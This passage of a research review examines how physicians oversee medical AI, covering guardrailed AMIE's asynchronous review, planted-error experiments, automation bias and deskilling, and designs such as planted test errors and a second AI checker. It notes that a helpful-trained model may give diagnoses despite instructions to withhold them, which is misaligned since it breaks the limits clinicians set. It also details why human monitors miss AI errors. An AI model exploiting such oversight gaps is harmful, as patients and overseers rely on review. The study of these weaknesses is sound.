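*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in the United States. It covered 461 video visits with physicians at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic, in June and July 2024. Before each visit, an AI from the company K Health asked the patient about 25 questions, read the patient's medical record, and suggested a diagnosis and treatment to the physician. The AI was a collection of more specialized models trained on records of past visits, rather than an LLM like GPT-4. Patients also saw some information about possible conditions, but only the physician received the treatment advice.

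Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. They judged the two equally good in about two thirds of visits, the AI's recommendation better in 20.8%, and the physician's decision better in 11.3%.

Physicians in the study had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. The study therefore doesn't show that physicians made good advice worse. It compares an AI with physicians who may not have seen its advice, so it can't show what happens when physicians consider that advice and reject it.

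The comparison also favored the AI in some ways. The study left out 133 visits in which the AI was unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department and so withheld its other recommendations. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and employees of K Health, which paid for the study, took part in the reviewing. But the design worked against the AI in one way, because the reviewers had transcripts of the video visits and could mark its advice down for missing something the patient had mentioned only to the physician.

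### Who makes better treatment decisions?

Some physicians accept that AI is good at diagnosis but think people should still choose the treatment. A diagnosis often has one right answer, whereas the best treatment depends on what the patient wants and can manage. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a 2-centimeter lung nodule found by chance in a hospital patient. Even if the nodule is probably cancer, the right choice may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a scan for one who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or occasional repeat imaging for one who has only a short time to live.

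Several results support this view. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the AI was better at noticing warning signs and following guidelines, but that physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the visit. In Boston, the reviewers judged clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. AI plans can also be dangerously incomplete. Across the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. (Doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.)

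AI has scored well on written cases. In the management trial, GPT-4 alone matched the physicians who used it and scored 8 points higher than those who did not, although that lead could be due to chance. GPT-4 even raised physicians' scores on questions that depended on the details of the individual case, from 34.9% to 42.4%. By 2026, many AI systems alone were scoring higher on management plans than physicians who used AI.

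These results are easier to reconcile if we separate finding facts from weighing them. A written case gives the physician and the AI the same facts, and there is little evidence that physicians now weigh them better than the AI does. With a real patient, the physician can learn facts that the AI doesn't have. She can hear a whoosh in an infant's chest, press a swollen calf, or find out that a patient won't come back for a biopsy. If she gives these facts to the AI, its advice may improve.

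That makes the physician more useful when she sees or talks to the patient than when she only reads a transcript of the AI's interview.

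## How can a physician approve the AI's advice before the patient sees it?

Under asynchronous oversight, the physician usually has only the transcript. She can't press the patient's calf or listen to their chest, but the AI's conclusions don't reach the patient until she approves them. Live supervision gives similar control but requires a physician to monitor every chat, as in the Boston study, which was published in *The Lancet* and announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

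In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues published guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE that lets the physician approve its advice later. The guardrails are limits that stop it from giving patients individualized medical advice itself. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old.

### How guardrailed AMIE works

The system uses three programs. One interviews the patient, one screens the interviewer's messages before the patient sees them, and one writes up the case.

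The interview has three phases. In the first, the interviewer collects the patient's main complaint, how it developed, and the patient's other illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information so far. It moves on when it has enough for an initial differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

In the second phase, the AI asks questions that could distinguish between the diagnoses on its list. If the man with the sore calf has talked only about his breathing, and the list includes both a chest infection and a pulmonary embolism, it should now ask about his legs. It revises the list after each answer but doesn't show it to him. Once it is confident in a diagnosis, or reaches another limit, it reads its summary back to him and asks for corrections and questions. It then tells him that a physician will receive the transcript.

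The screening program checks each of the interviewer's replies before the patient sees it, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one even when instructed to withhold advice. If the program finds individualized medical advice, it rewrites the reply up to three times, since more attempts would make the chat too slow. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, AMIE said that the worry was natural but that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

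It is often hard to say what counts as advice. While developing the screening program, the researchers had three people label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, and their labels matched only 80% of the time. In one of the study's consultations, AMIE told an actor who had reported a blood pressure reading that a more detailed log would be helpful. This is a request for information, but it also comes close to telling the patient to monitor his blood pressure.

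After the interview, the third program writes a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and Plan. In a text chat, the Objective part can contain only what the patient can report, such as a temperature taken at home. The program writes the parts in order, so that the conclusions follow from the recorded facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

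The physician reviews all this on a screen that ten outpatient physicians helped to design. All ten wanted the SOAP format and easy access to the full transcript. The reviewing physician can edit any part of the note and the message. She then either sends the message or asks the patient to have a follow-up consultation.

### The simulated study

Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with clinicians who, like AMIE, had to withhold advice during a text chat and then write a note and a draft message. Actors played each of 60 cases three times, once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (ten of each). Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients but often work under a physician's supervision.

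Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Nineteen other physicians then graded the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individualized medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
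| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Final result rated favorably overall | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The graders flagged 10% of AMIE's conversations as possibly containing advice, but found none that definitely did. They found definite advice in 15% of the physicians' conversations and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One physician told an actor playing a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that she should have a blood test because her dose needed adjusting, before any reviewer had seen the case. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the definition of advice was vague and only one grader judged each conversation.

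The warning signs came from lists of ten questions per case, and a good clinician wouldn't normally ask all ten, so 64.2% is not a failing score. Still, missing the question about the man's leg would matter a great deal. An automated grader produced the figures for diagnoses and next steps.

Stutz and Harris warn against concluding from the table that AMIE is a better clinician than the people it competed with. Physicians normally tell patients what they think, and their training teaches them to choose questions that test a diagnosis, so the ban on sharing a diagnosis may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation. Nurses' training puts more weight on the patient's own experience of the illness. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also had more years of practice than the physicians, which may help explain why they did better. None of the clinicians had trained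 for this workflow, while an AI can follow unfamiliar instructions without practice. The consultations were also text-only, with actors and invented cases. The study is therefore decent evidence that an AI can do this particular job, but weak evidence about how it compares with a physician who works in her usual way.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. This figure is rough because the consultation times come from Tu and colleagues' earlier AMIE study, which had other physicians and other cases. If it is accurate, a physician could review five cases in the time she would need to interview three patients. She would also have to call back the 6.7% of patients whose messages she did not approve. If each call took as long as a full consultation, she could handle three patients in the time she would need to interview two.

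That is a useful saving. The physician no longer has to be free when the patient wants to talk, but she still has to spend more than half the time of a consultation on each case, so Vedadi and colleagues go too far when they write that their design removes the bottleneck of clinician availability.

Part of the reason is that AMIE writes too much. Its notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', and reviewers spent slightly more time on them. The researchers later interviewed seven of the reviewers, who found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. They asked for bullet points instead of AMIE's long paragraphs. A newer model with a better instruction could probably fix this.

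### What the reviewers' edits changed

The reviewer's edits made AMIE's differential diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. When the graders compared the 60 lists before and after editing, 4 had got better, 43 were about as good, and 13 had got worse.

If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about one time in 20. The harm may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. There is stronger evidence that review did not noticeably improve the diagnoses.

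One explanation is that AMIE's lists left little to improve. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 91.7% of cases, and a top rating can only stay the same or fall. The same reviewers improved 20% of the physicians' lists and about 17% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this pattern could be regression toward the mean, in which very good scores tend to fall and poor ones tend to rise when someone measures again. We would also expect this pattern if a reviewer helps only when her own judgment is better than the draft.

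Reviewers also often edited AMIE's notes to shorten them, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. This may save the next reader time, but a grader may score the shorter note lower. The reviewers also didn't know which tests or specialists their imaginary clinic could offer, and nobody had trained them for the task. They might do better with training and in a real clinic.

Reviewers' edits to the plans tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up advice better. Reviewers commonly added a missing test or told the patient to seek more urgent care. They also caught details that AMIE had got wrong. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Clinicians misremembered things about as often as AMIE made them up, and reviewers consistently corrected what AMIE made up. The transcript probably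 helped, since a reviewer who saw only the note would have had nothing to check it against.

Approval is also supposed to stop the rare message that could kill someone, a benefit that average ratings can't capture. Like Boston's hundred chats, 60 cases are too few to show how often that would happen. A physician who makes 13 lists a little worse but stops the message that would keep the man with the clot at home has done far more good than harm. So the result doesn't show that patients would be safer without the reviewer.

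But it doesn't show that she would stop that message either. The graders thought 43.3% of the messages in AMIE's cases had not been edited appropriately, and considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. Reviewers and graders both had a median of 12 years' experience, so some of this is disagreement between similarly experienced physicians. Still, if two experienced physicians often disagree about what a message should say, a patient can't take one physician's approval as proof that the advice is right.

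An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse, according to Medical Economics. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of the essay, says that clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model. Vedadi and colleagues' results give this some support when the task is to rank diagnoses from a transcript that both the AI and the physician have read, but less when the physician can phone the patient and learn something new, which the reviewers in their study could not do.

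### The cost of waiting

A physician's review can't help a patient who needs care before the physician opens the case. How much this delay matters depends almost entirely on which patients the service accepts.

Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, runs a message-only service in which patients fill in a questionnaire and clinicians answer without AI. *Clinical Characteristics of an Emergency Department-led Asynchronous Care Platform* (Shah, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 343 requests, from December 2023 to October 2024. The service handles urinary infections, yeast infections, red eyes, cold sores, birth control and emergency contraception. It automatically directs anyone with another complaint to a video or in-person visit. Software highlights worrying answers in each questionnaire, such as a high fever or pain in the side, before an emergency physician or physician assistant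 reads it.

Clinicians moved 18 of the 343 requests (5.2%) to a video visit or other care. Within a week, five patients received a different diagnosis, usually because one urinary or vaginal infection had looked like another. The researchers found no hospital admissions among those five, although they couldn't see visits outside Mount Sinai. They also cite a much larger Kaiser Permanente study in California, in which about 9% of patients with urinary infections needed follow-up within a week, whether they had used messages, the phone or video.

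The service is open for 76 of the 168 hours in a week. A woman whose urinary infection begins at half past five on a Sunday afternoon has to wait until half past eight on Monday morning or go somewhere else. She will have a miserable night but is unlikely to be in danger. The service limits the risk of delay largely by accepting only certain complaints. It would have sent the breathless man to a video or in-person visit before anyone had to review his case.

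A chatbot that interviews people about any symptom lacks this protection. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted to phone patients, order tests directly, or call an ambulance. The drafts could also understate the urgency of a case. The paper's illustration of the review screen shows a real AMIE note that didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care.

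The most obvious remedy is a fixed emergency rule that sudden breathlessness triggers the instruction to call an ambulance, even if the AI attributes it to a chest infection. To stay within the guardrail, a clinic could show the warning to everyone at the start, as general health information, and repeat it whenever a patient reports one of the listed symptoms. The rule might still not trigger if the man typed that he felt "a bit puffed", so a yes-or-no question is safer than relying on the AI to interpret his words.

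A service could also promise a quick review at any hour, but this would use up much of the physician time that asynchronous oversight saves. Suppose a review takes six minutes and two patients an hour write in at night. The physician on duty would work for 12 minutes of every hour and be paid to wait for the other 48. A large service can spread this cost over more patients. A small clinic would probably let the cases wait until morning to save money, but the delay would be dangerous for a patient with a blood clot.

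Less obviously, waiting can also leave patients with questions they can't ask. AMIE invites questions at the end of the interview, when the patient doesn't yet know what the physician will advise. If the man later reads that he needs a scan, he may want to know whether it can wait until tomorrow or what happens if he refuses. In an ordinary consultation he would just ask, but here he has only a message, unless the clinic offers a way to reply. A frightened patient who gets no answer from AMIE about cancer can also get an unreviewed opinion from ChatGPT within seconds. Someone facing a night of waiting has a reason to do this that the actors didn't have.

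### Similar services in 2026

Guardrailed AMIE is not in routine use. In August 2026, Google still described AMIE as a research system that needed more study before clinical deployment. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare Google's AI with standard practice for real patients. The trial was under way by August, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Schaekermann and Chen list asynchronous oversight among the research that led up to the trial, but the trial may not test it.

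Companies already sell services that resemble this design. One company is K Health, whose AI Zeltzer and colleagues studied at Cedars-Sinai. Clinicians read the chatbot's interview and deal with the patient themselves. Vedadi and colleagues report that a physician reviews every prescription before the company issues it. Pennic (2026) reports in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that the health system added K Health's PatientGPT to its patient portal in August 2026, along with same-day virtual primary care.

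PatientGPT offers visits by message without an appointment. When it detects that a question needs clinical judgment, it drafts a reply and passes the whole conversation to a nurse, according to K Health's *The Intelligent Front Door*. This is close to asynchronous oversight, with a nurse in the physician's place. But the nurse can review the reply only if the software detects that the question is clinical, and the health system sets the threshold for handing over. If the man asks only how to soothe a sore calf after gardening, PatientGPT might treat his question as a request for general information. K Health also uses another program to score the conversations against the health system's rules. This scoring can reveal such failures, but it is not a clinician's approval.

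Lotus Health, a startup that calls its product an AI doctor, offers free primary care around the clock, and board-certified physicians review the AI's guidance, according to Health Tech World's *Lotus Health raises US$35m Series A*. This counts as asynchronous oversight only if the physicians review the guidance before the patient reads it. That will be expensive for a free, round-the-clock service because, like the clinic with the idle night physician, it must pay physicians even when they have nothing to review.

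In 2025, the Chinese company Synyi AI opened a pilot clinic in Saudi Arabia that patients visit in person. They describe their symptoms on a tablet to an AI called Dr. Hua, human assistants collect cardiograms and X-rays, and the AI proposes a treatment plan. On routine visits, a doctor approves the plan without examining the patient, Business Standard reports. The pilot covers about 30 respiratory conditions and is meant to produce data for regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic*.

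A doctor who signs a plan there has more information than AMIE's reviewers did, because she can see test results as well as the patient's account. The man with the sore calf might well go to such a clinic, since he thinks he has a chest problem. Neither a cardiogram nor an ordinary chest X-ray can rule out a clot in his lungs, so the doctor would still have to notice the mention of his calf in the AI's notes. If she does, she can walk over and examine him, because she is on hand for emergencies.

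## Do physicians catch the AI's mistakes when they sign off?

Every approval scheme relies on physicians to notice when the AI is wrong. The most direct test is to plant mistakes and count how many they miss.

### Planted errors in patient messages

Many patients can write to their physicians through an online portal, and some hospitals use an LLM to draft the replies. A physician reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. This is probably the most common way physicians approve AI advice before patients see it.

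In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed replies on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each flawed reply, and only one fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

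Ratwani, the study's senior author, doesn't blame the physicians. "We as humans generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks," he said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

There were only four flawed replies, so the average depends a lot on how obvious those errors were. The physicians also knew that no real patient was waiting, which may have made them less careful. But more than one reply in five was wrong, probably a far higher rate than in a good service today, and frequent errors should keep reviewers alert. The figure for a working clinic could therefore be higher or lower than two thirds.

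An older experiment, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), examined how starting from an AI draft affects a physician's own judgment. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered invented messages from cancer patients on their own, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. In 156 ratings of the drafts, the oncologists judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Usually the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear.

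So physicians can recognize dangerous drafts, at least when they are asked on a questionnaire to look for danger. We don't know how many they overlooked, because there were no planted errors and no answer key.

The edited replies also stayed close to the drafts. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The content of the edited replies was also much closer to the drafts than to what the oncologists had written alone. GPT-4 was less likely than the oncologists to tell patients to come in, and more likely to explain how they could look after themselves. A physician who would have told the man with the sore calf to come in today might therefore approve a draft that advises rest and a warm compress, because it seems reasonable.

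When oncologists worked from the AI's drafts, agreement between those who answered the same message rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients are then more likely to get the same advice whoever is on duty, which helps them if the draft is right but spreads the error if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians were adopting the model's assessment as well as its wording.

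Clinicians in real hospitals don't approve every reply that AI drafts for patients. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots used few drafts and almost always edited those they sent. But in a hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages, and those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its text.

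These figures don't measure how many errors got through, because a physician can discard a draft for being too long, or change its greeting and leave the medical error in. They are still somewhat reassuring, since clinicians who discard most drafts are at least making a choice.

### Wrong suggestions during diagnosis

One possible solution is to train physicians to be skeptical of AI. A randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about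 70% of participants chose to consult the AI.

Physicians given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases.

The gap between the groups probably overstates how far the AI misled the physicians. The comparison group received good advice, so a physician who ignored every planted error would still have scored lower than one who was given the right answer. A third group working without AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. Still, the course clearly did not reliably protect the physicians from the AI's errors, since a doctor who consistently spotted them could have fallen back on her own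 judgment and the usual reference works.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* does separate them, because its participants, nearly all dermatologists, answered each question before seeing the AI's answer. This is the 2026 study in which citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The AI was CORA, a system that runs on Llama-4 Scout and looks up and cites medical texts. When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases.

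Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some of the wrong answers may simply have been more plausible. But a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

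Another study appears to show that physicians resist bad advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with suggestions from an image-recognition model. In one version, GPT-4V explained the suggestions in words. Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' final accuracy. Members of the public did much worse when the AI was wrong, although they had the simpler task of telling moles from melanomas.

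The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, which left few correct answers for a bad suggestion to spoil. Better evidence that expertise protects people is that medical students deferred to the AI more often than physicians did on the same task.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is part of the explanation, but it partly results from sensible behavior. A physician who has read 200 good drafts in a row has reason to expect the next one to be good. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. If the AI errs in 2% of drafts, a physician who reviews 40 a day will receive fewer than one with an error per day on average.

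Volume and time pressure make this worse. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that review adds work for clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention. Drafting software can also create unnecessary reading. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

Careful review may also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 messages and found that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The drafts often contained errors or lacked relevant follow-up questions. A physician with a full inbox can save time by reading the drafts less closely.

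Reviewers normally rely on muddled writing as a clue that a tired colleague may have made a mistake, but an LLM writes about a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as about a right one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

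Omissions are also hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. It also cites a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions even with the source document beside them.

A physician who knows the patient can notice things that a stranger can't. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing an LLM's drafts. Their most common kind of edit adapted a generic answer to local practice and their patients' expectations. A patient's own doctor might also remember that he never complains, and phone him, while a reviewer who has never met him has only the text to go on.

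### Whether using AI erodes the reviewer's skill

To catch an error, a physician needs to judge the case better than the AI did. If she relies on the AI for years, she may lose some of the skill she needs to check it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centers began using AI to point out suspicious spots in other colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. Exposure to AI still predicted a lower rate after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

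Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures per day, could account for some of the drop.

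However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI. The two findings need not conflict. A doctor could learn to find growths herself when the AI marks ones she overlooked, but she could also look less carefully if she expects the AI to find them.

Colonoscopy depends on visual search, so neither result is strong evidence about reading transcripts. The worry still applies to asynchronous oversight, perhaps more strongly, because the reviewing physician no longer interviews the patient. Experienced reviewers learned to notice missing questions through thousands of conversations with patients, and a physician who spends her first ten years approving drafts might not develop that skill.

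### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also turn a good answer into a bad one, as happened with some of AMIE's lists of diagnoses. Whether review helps overall depends on three numbers. Suppose that the AI errs at rate *e*, that the reviewer fixes a share *d* of the errors, and that she spoils a share *o* of the correct answers. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and those she introduces make up (1 − *e*)*o*. The final error rate is therefore:

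*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The table applies this to three imaginary reviewers. The middle one catches errors about as often as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

| AI's error rate | Fixes 50%, spoils 3% | Fixes 33%, spoils 3% | Fixes 50%, spoils 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

A physician who improves a weak AI's answers can make a strong AI's answers worse. If she fixes half the errors and spoils 3% of the correct answers, she reduces the error rate only when the AI is wrong in more than about 5.7% of cases. At an AI error rate of 2%, there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so spoiling even a small share of them can add more errors than she removes. Even if she caught every error, spoiling 3% of the correct answers would leave 2.9% of the final answers wrong, compared with 2% without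 her review.

So the best way to improve review of a strong AI may be to discourage needless changes as well as make reviewers more suspicious. A service could tell physicians to change the diagnosis or plan only when they can name the AI's mistake.

The published counts from the dermatology study with CORA allow a rough estimate of the real rates. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases, so *d* was 34%. In the 644 cases where CORA was right, their final answers were wrong in 67, so *o* was 10%. CORA's help reduced the physicians' error rate from 29% to 17.4%, but patients would have received more correct answers from CORA alone.

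This tests sign-off only indirectly. The physicians gave their own answers first and then decided whether to switch, while a reviewer has to decide whether to change a finished draft. She probably tends to leave the draft as it is, so she spoils fewer correct answers but also fixes fewer wrong ones. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the physicians had no patient to call.

The model's most serious simplification is that it counts all errors equally. At an AI error rate of 2%, the first reviewer in the table fixes 10 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces about 29. Review is still worthwhile if the errors she fixes are on average more than three times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true. For example, the benefit of sending one man with a blood clot to hospital outweighs the harm of 29 unnecessary blood tests.

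We don't know whether reviewers catch the worst errors more often than the trivial ones. A physician will presumably notice a tenfold overdose, but the dangerous drafts in Chen and colleagues' study mostly misjudged urgency, which can look like a small difference in wording ("see a doctor if this doesn't improve" instead of "go to hospital now").

The three numbers also affect one another. When *e* falls, *d* may fall too, because the reviewer stops paying attention. *d* is also probably higher for a physician who can phone the patient than for one who only reads. Values of *d* and *o* measured in one clinic may therefore not hold in another clinic, or for next year's model.

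### Designs that might improve review

In a 2024 *JAMA* commentary, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter discussed the danger of relying on clinicians' vigilance and suggested design strategies to support it, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). Researchers have tested some designs much more than others.

Physicians are harder to mislead when they write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly varied whether physicians saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis, and found that they deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. With GPT-4V's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

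But the order made no difference to final accuracy in that study. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the published version of the GPT-4 trial described earlier. In that trial, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are compatible because deferring to the AI helps when it is usually right but hurts when it is wrong. Judging first therefore protects patients against the AI's errors but gives up some of the benefit of its correct answers. A reviewer who has to work through each transcript before seeing the draft also loses part of the time savings that justified asynchronous oversight.

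Just telling physicians to think harder seems to do little. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to interrupt hasty reasoning, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

If the AI marked the parts of a draft it was unsure about, a physician could focus on checking those. This requires the AI to report lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, and the confidence reported by ChatGPT Health and AMIE was of little use for this. Explanations are not a substitute. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the harm.

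In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians were no more accurate with verbal explanations than with a bare suggestion, but their confidence matched their accuracy better, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague. The CORA researchers propose other designs that seem worth testing, such as a warning when the search found only weak evidence, or a label that shows whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same subject.

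**The clinic plants test errors.** A clinic could routinely slip known errors into the queue, as Biro and colleagues did once. If a physician approved a message with a planted error, the software would have to block it before it reached a patient. The clinic could then make its own estimate of *d* from these tests, and of *o* by checking the edits to correct drafts. It can't know whether its review helps without these numbers.

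Grading individual physicians this way would be slow, because the clinic would need roughly 100 planted errors to estimate one physician's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Pooling the results of a whole team is quicker. Biro and colleagues used planted errors only to measure physicians' performance, so we can't tell from their experiment whether regular tests would keep reviewers alert. Regular tests might do so by making errors less rare, but they might also annoy physicians, who would have to spend time on fictional patients.

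**A clinic could cap the number of cases a physician reviews per hour.** This would address time pressure directly, since nobody can review a case properly in ten seconds, but more time is probably not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. A cap also makes each review more expensive, which gives the clinic a financial reason to set the cap too high.

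**A second AI checks the first.** Software doesn't get tired, and it can read every transcript in full. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical visits, cites a vendor's research comparing two reviews of the same AI-written notes. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in that comparison, and some of the extra findings may be false alarms. False alarms would take up physicians' time and could lead them to add errors to correct notes.

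A second AI is no better than physicians at catching omissions. The best set-ups in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of them. Combining the two could still help. If a physician and an AI each catch a third of the errors independently, together they catch 56%, but if they catch the same third, the second check adds nothing. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* treats this overlap as the deciding question, so any health system should find out whether its clinicians and its AI make mistakes on the same patients.

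**The AI and the physician divide the cases.** Review helps most where the AI is most often wrong, so a service could send only those cases to a physician, as Rajpurkar proposes for X-rays. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of all cases, but in 12% of the tenth it marks as uncertain. If the first reviewer in the table checks only that tenth, the overall error rate falls to 1.7%. If she checks everything, it rises to 3.9%. Checking only the tenth also gives her ten times as long for each case.

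The CORA study suggests that such sorting is possible. When most of the physicians who rated CORA's citations thought at least one supported its answer, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But the physicians had to read the citations to sort the questions this way, so a service would need software that can do the same.

Sorting by confidence would still miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Sorting by symptoms as well would be safer, so that anyone with sudden breathlessness goes to a physician regardless of the AI's confidence.

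## Can physician review be reduced as an AI proves itself?

A service can have physicians check everything at first, then check less as the AI builds a good record. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI decides whether patients can keep taking a medicine a clinician has already prescribed.

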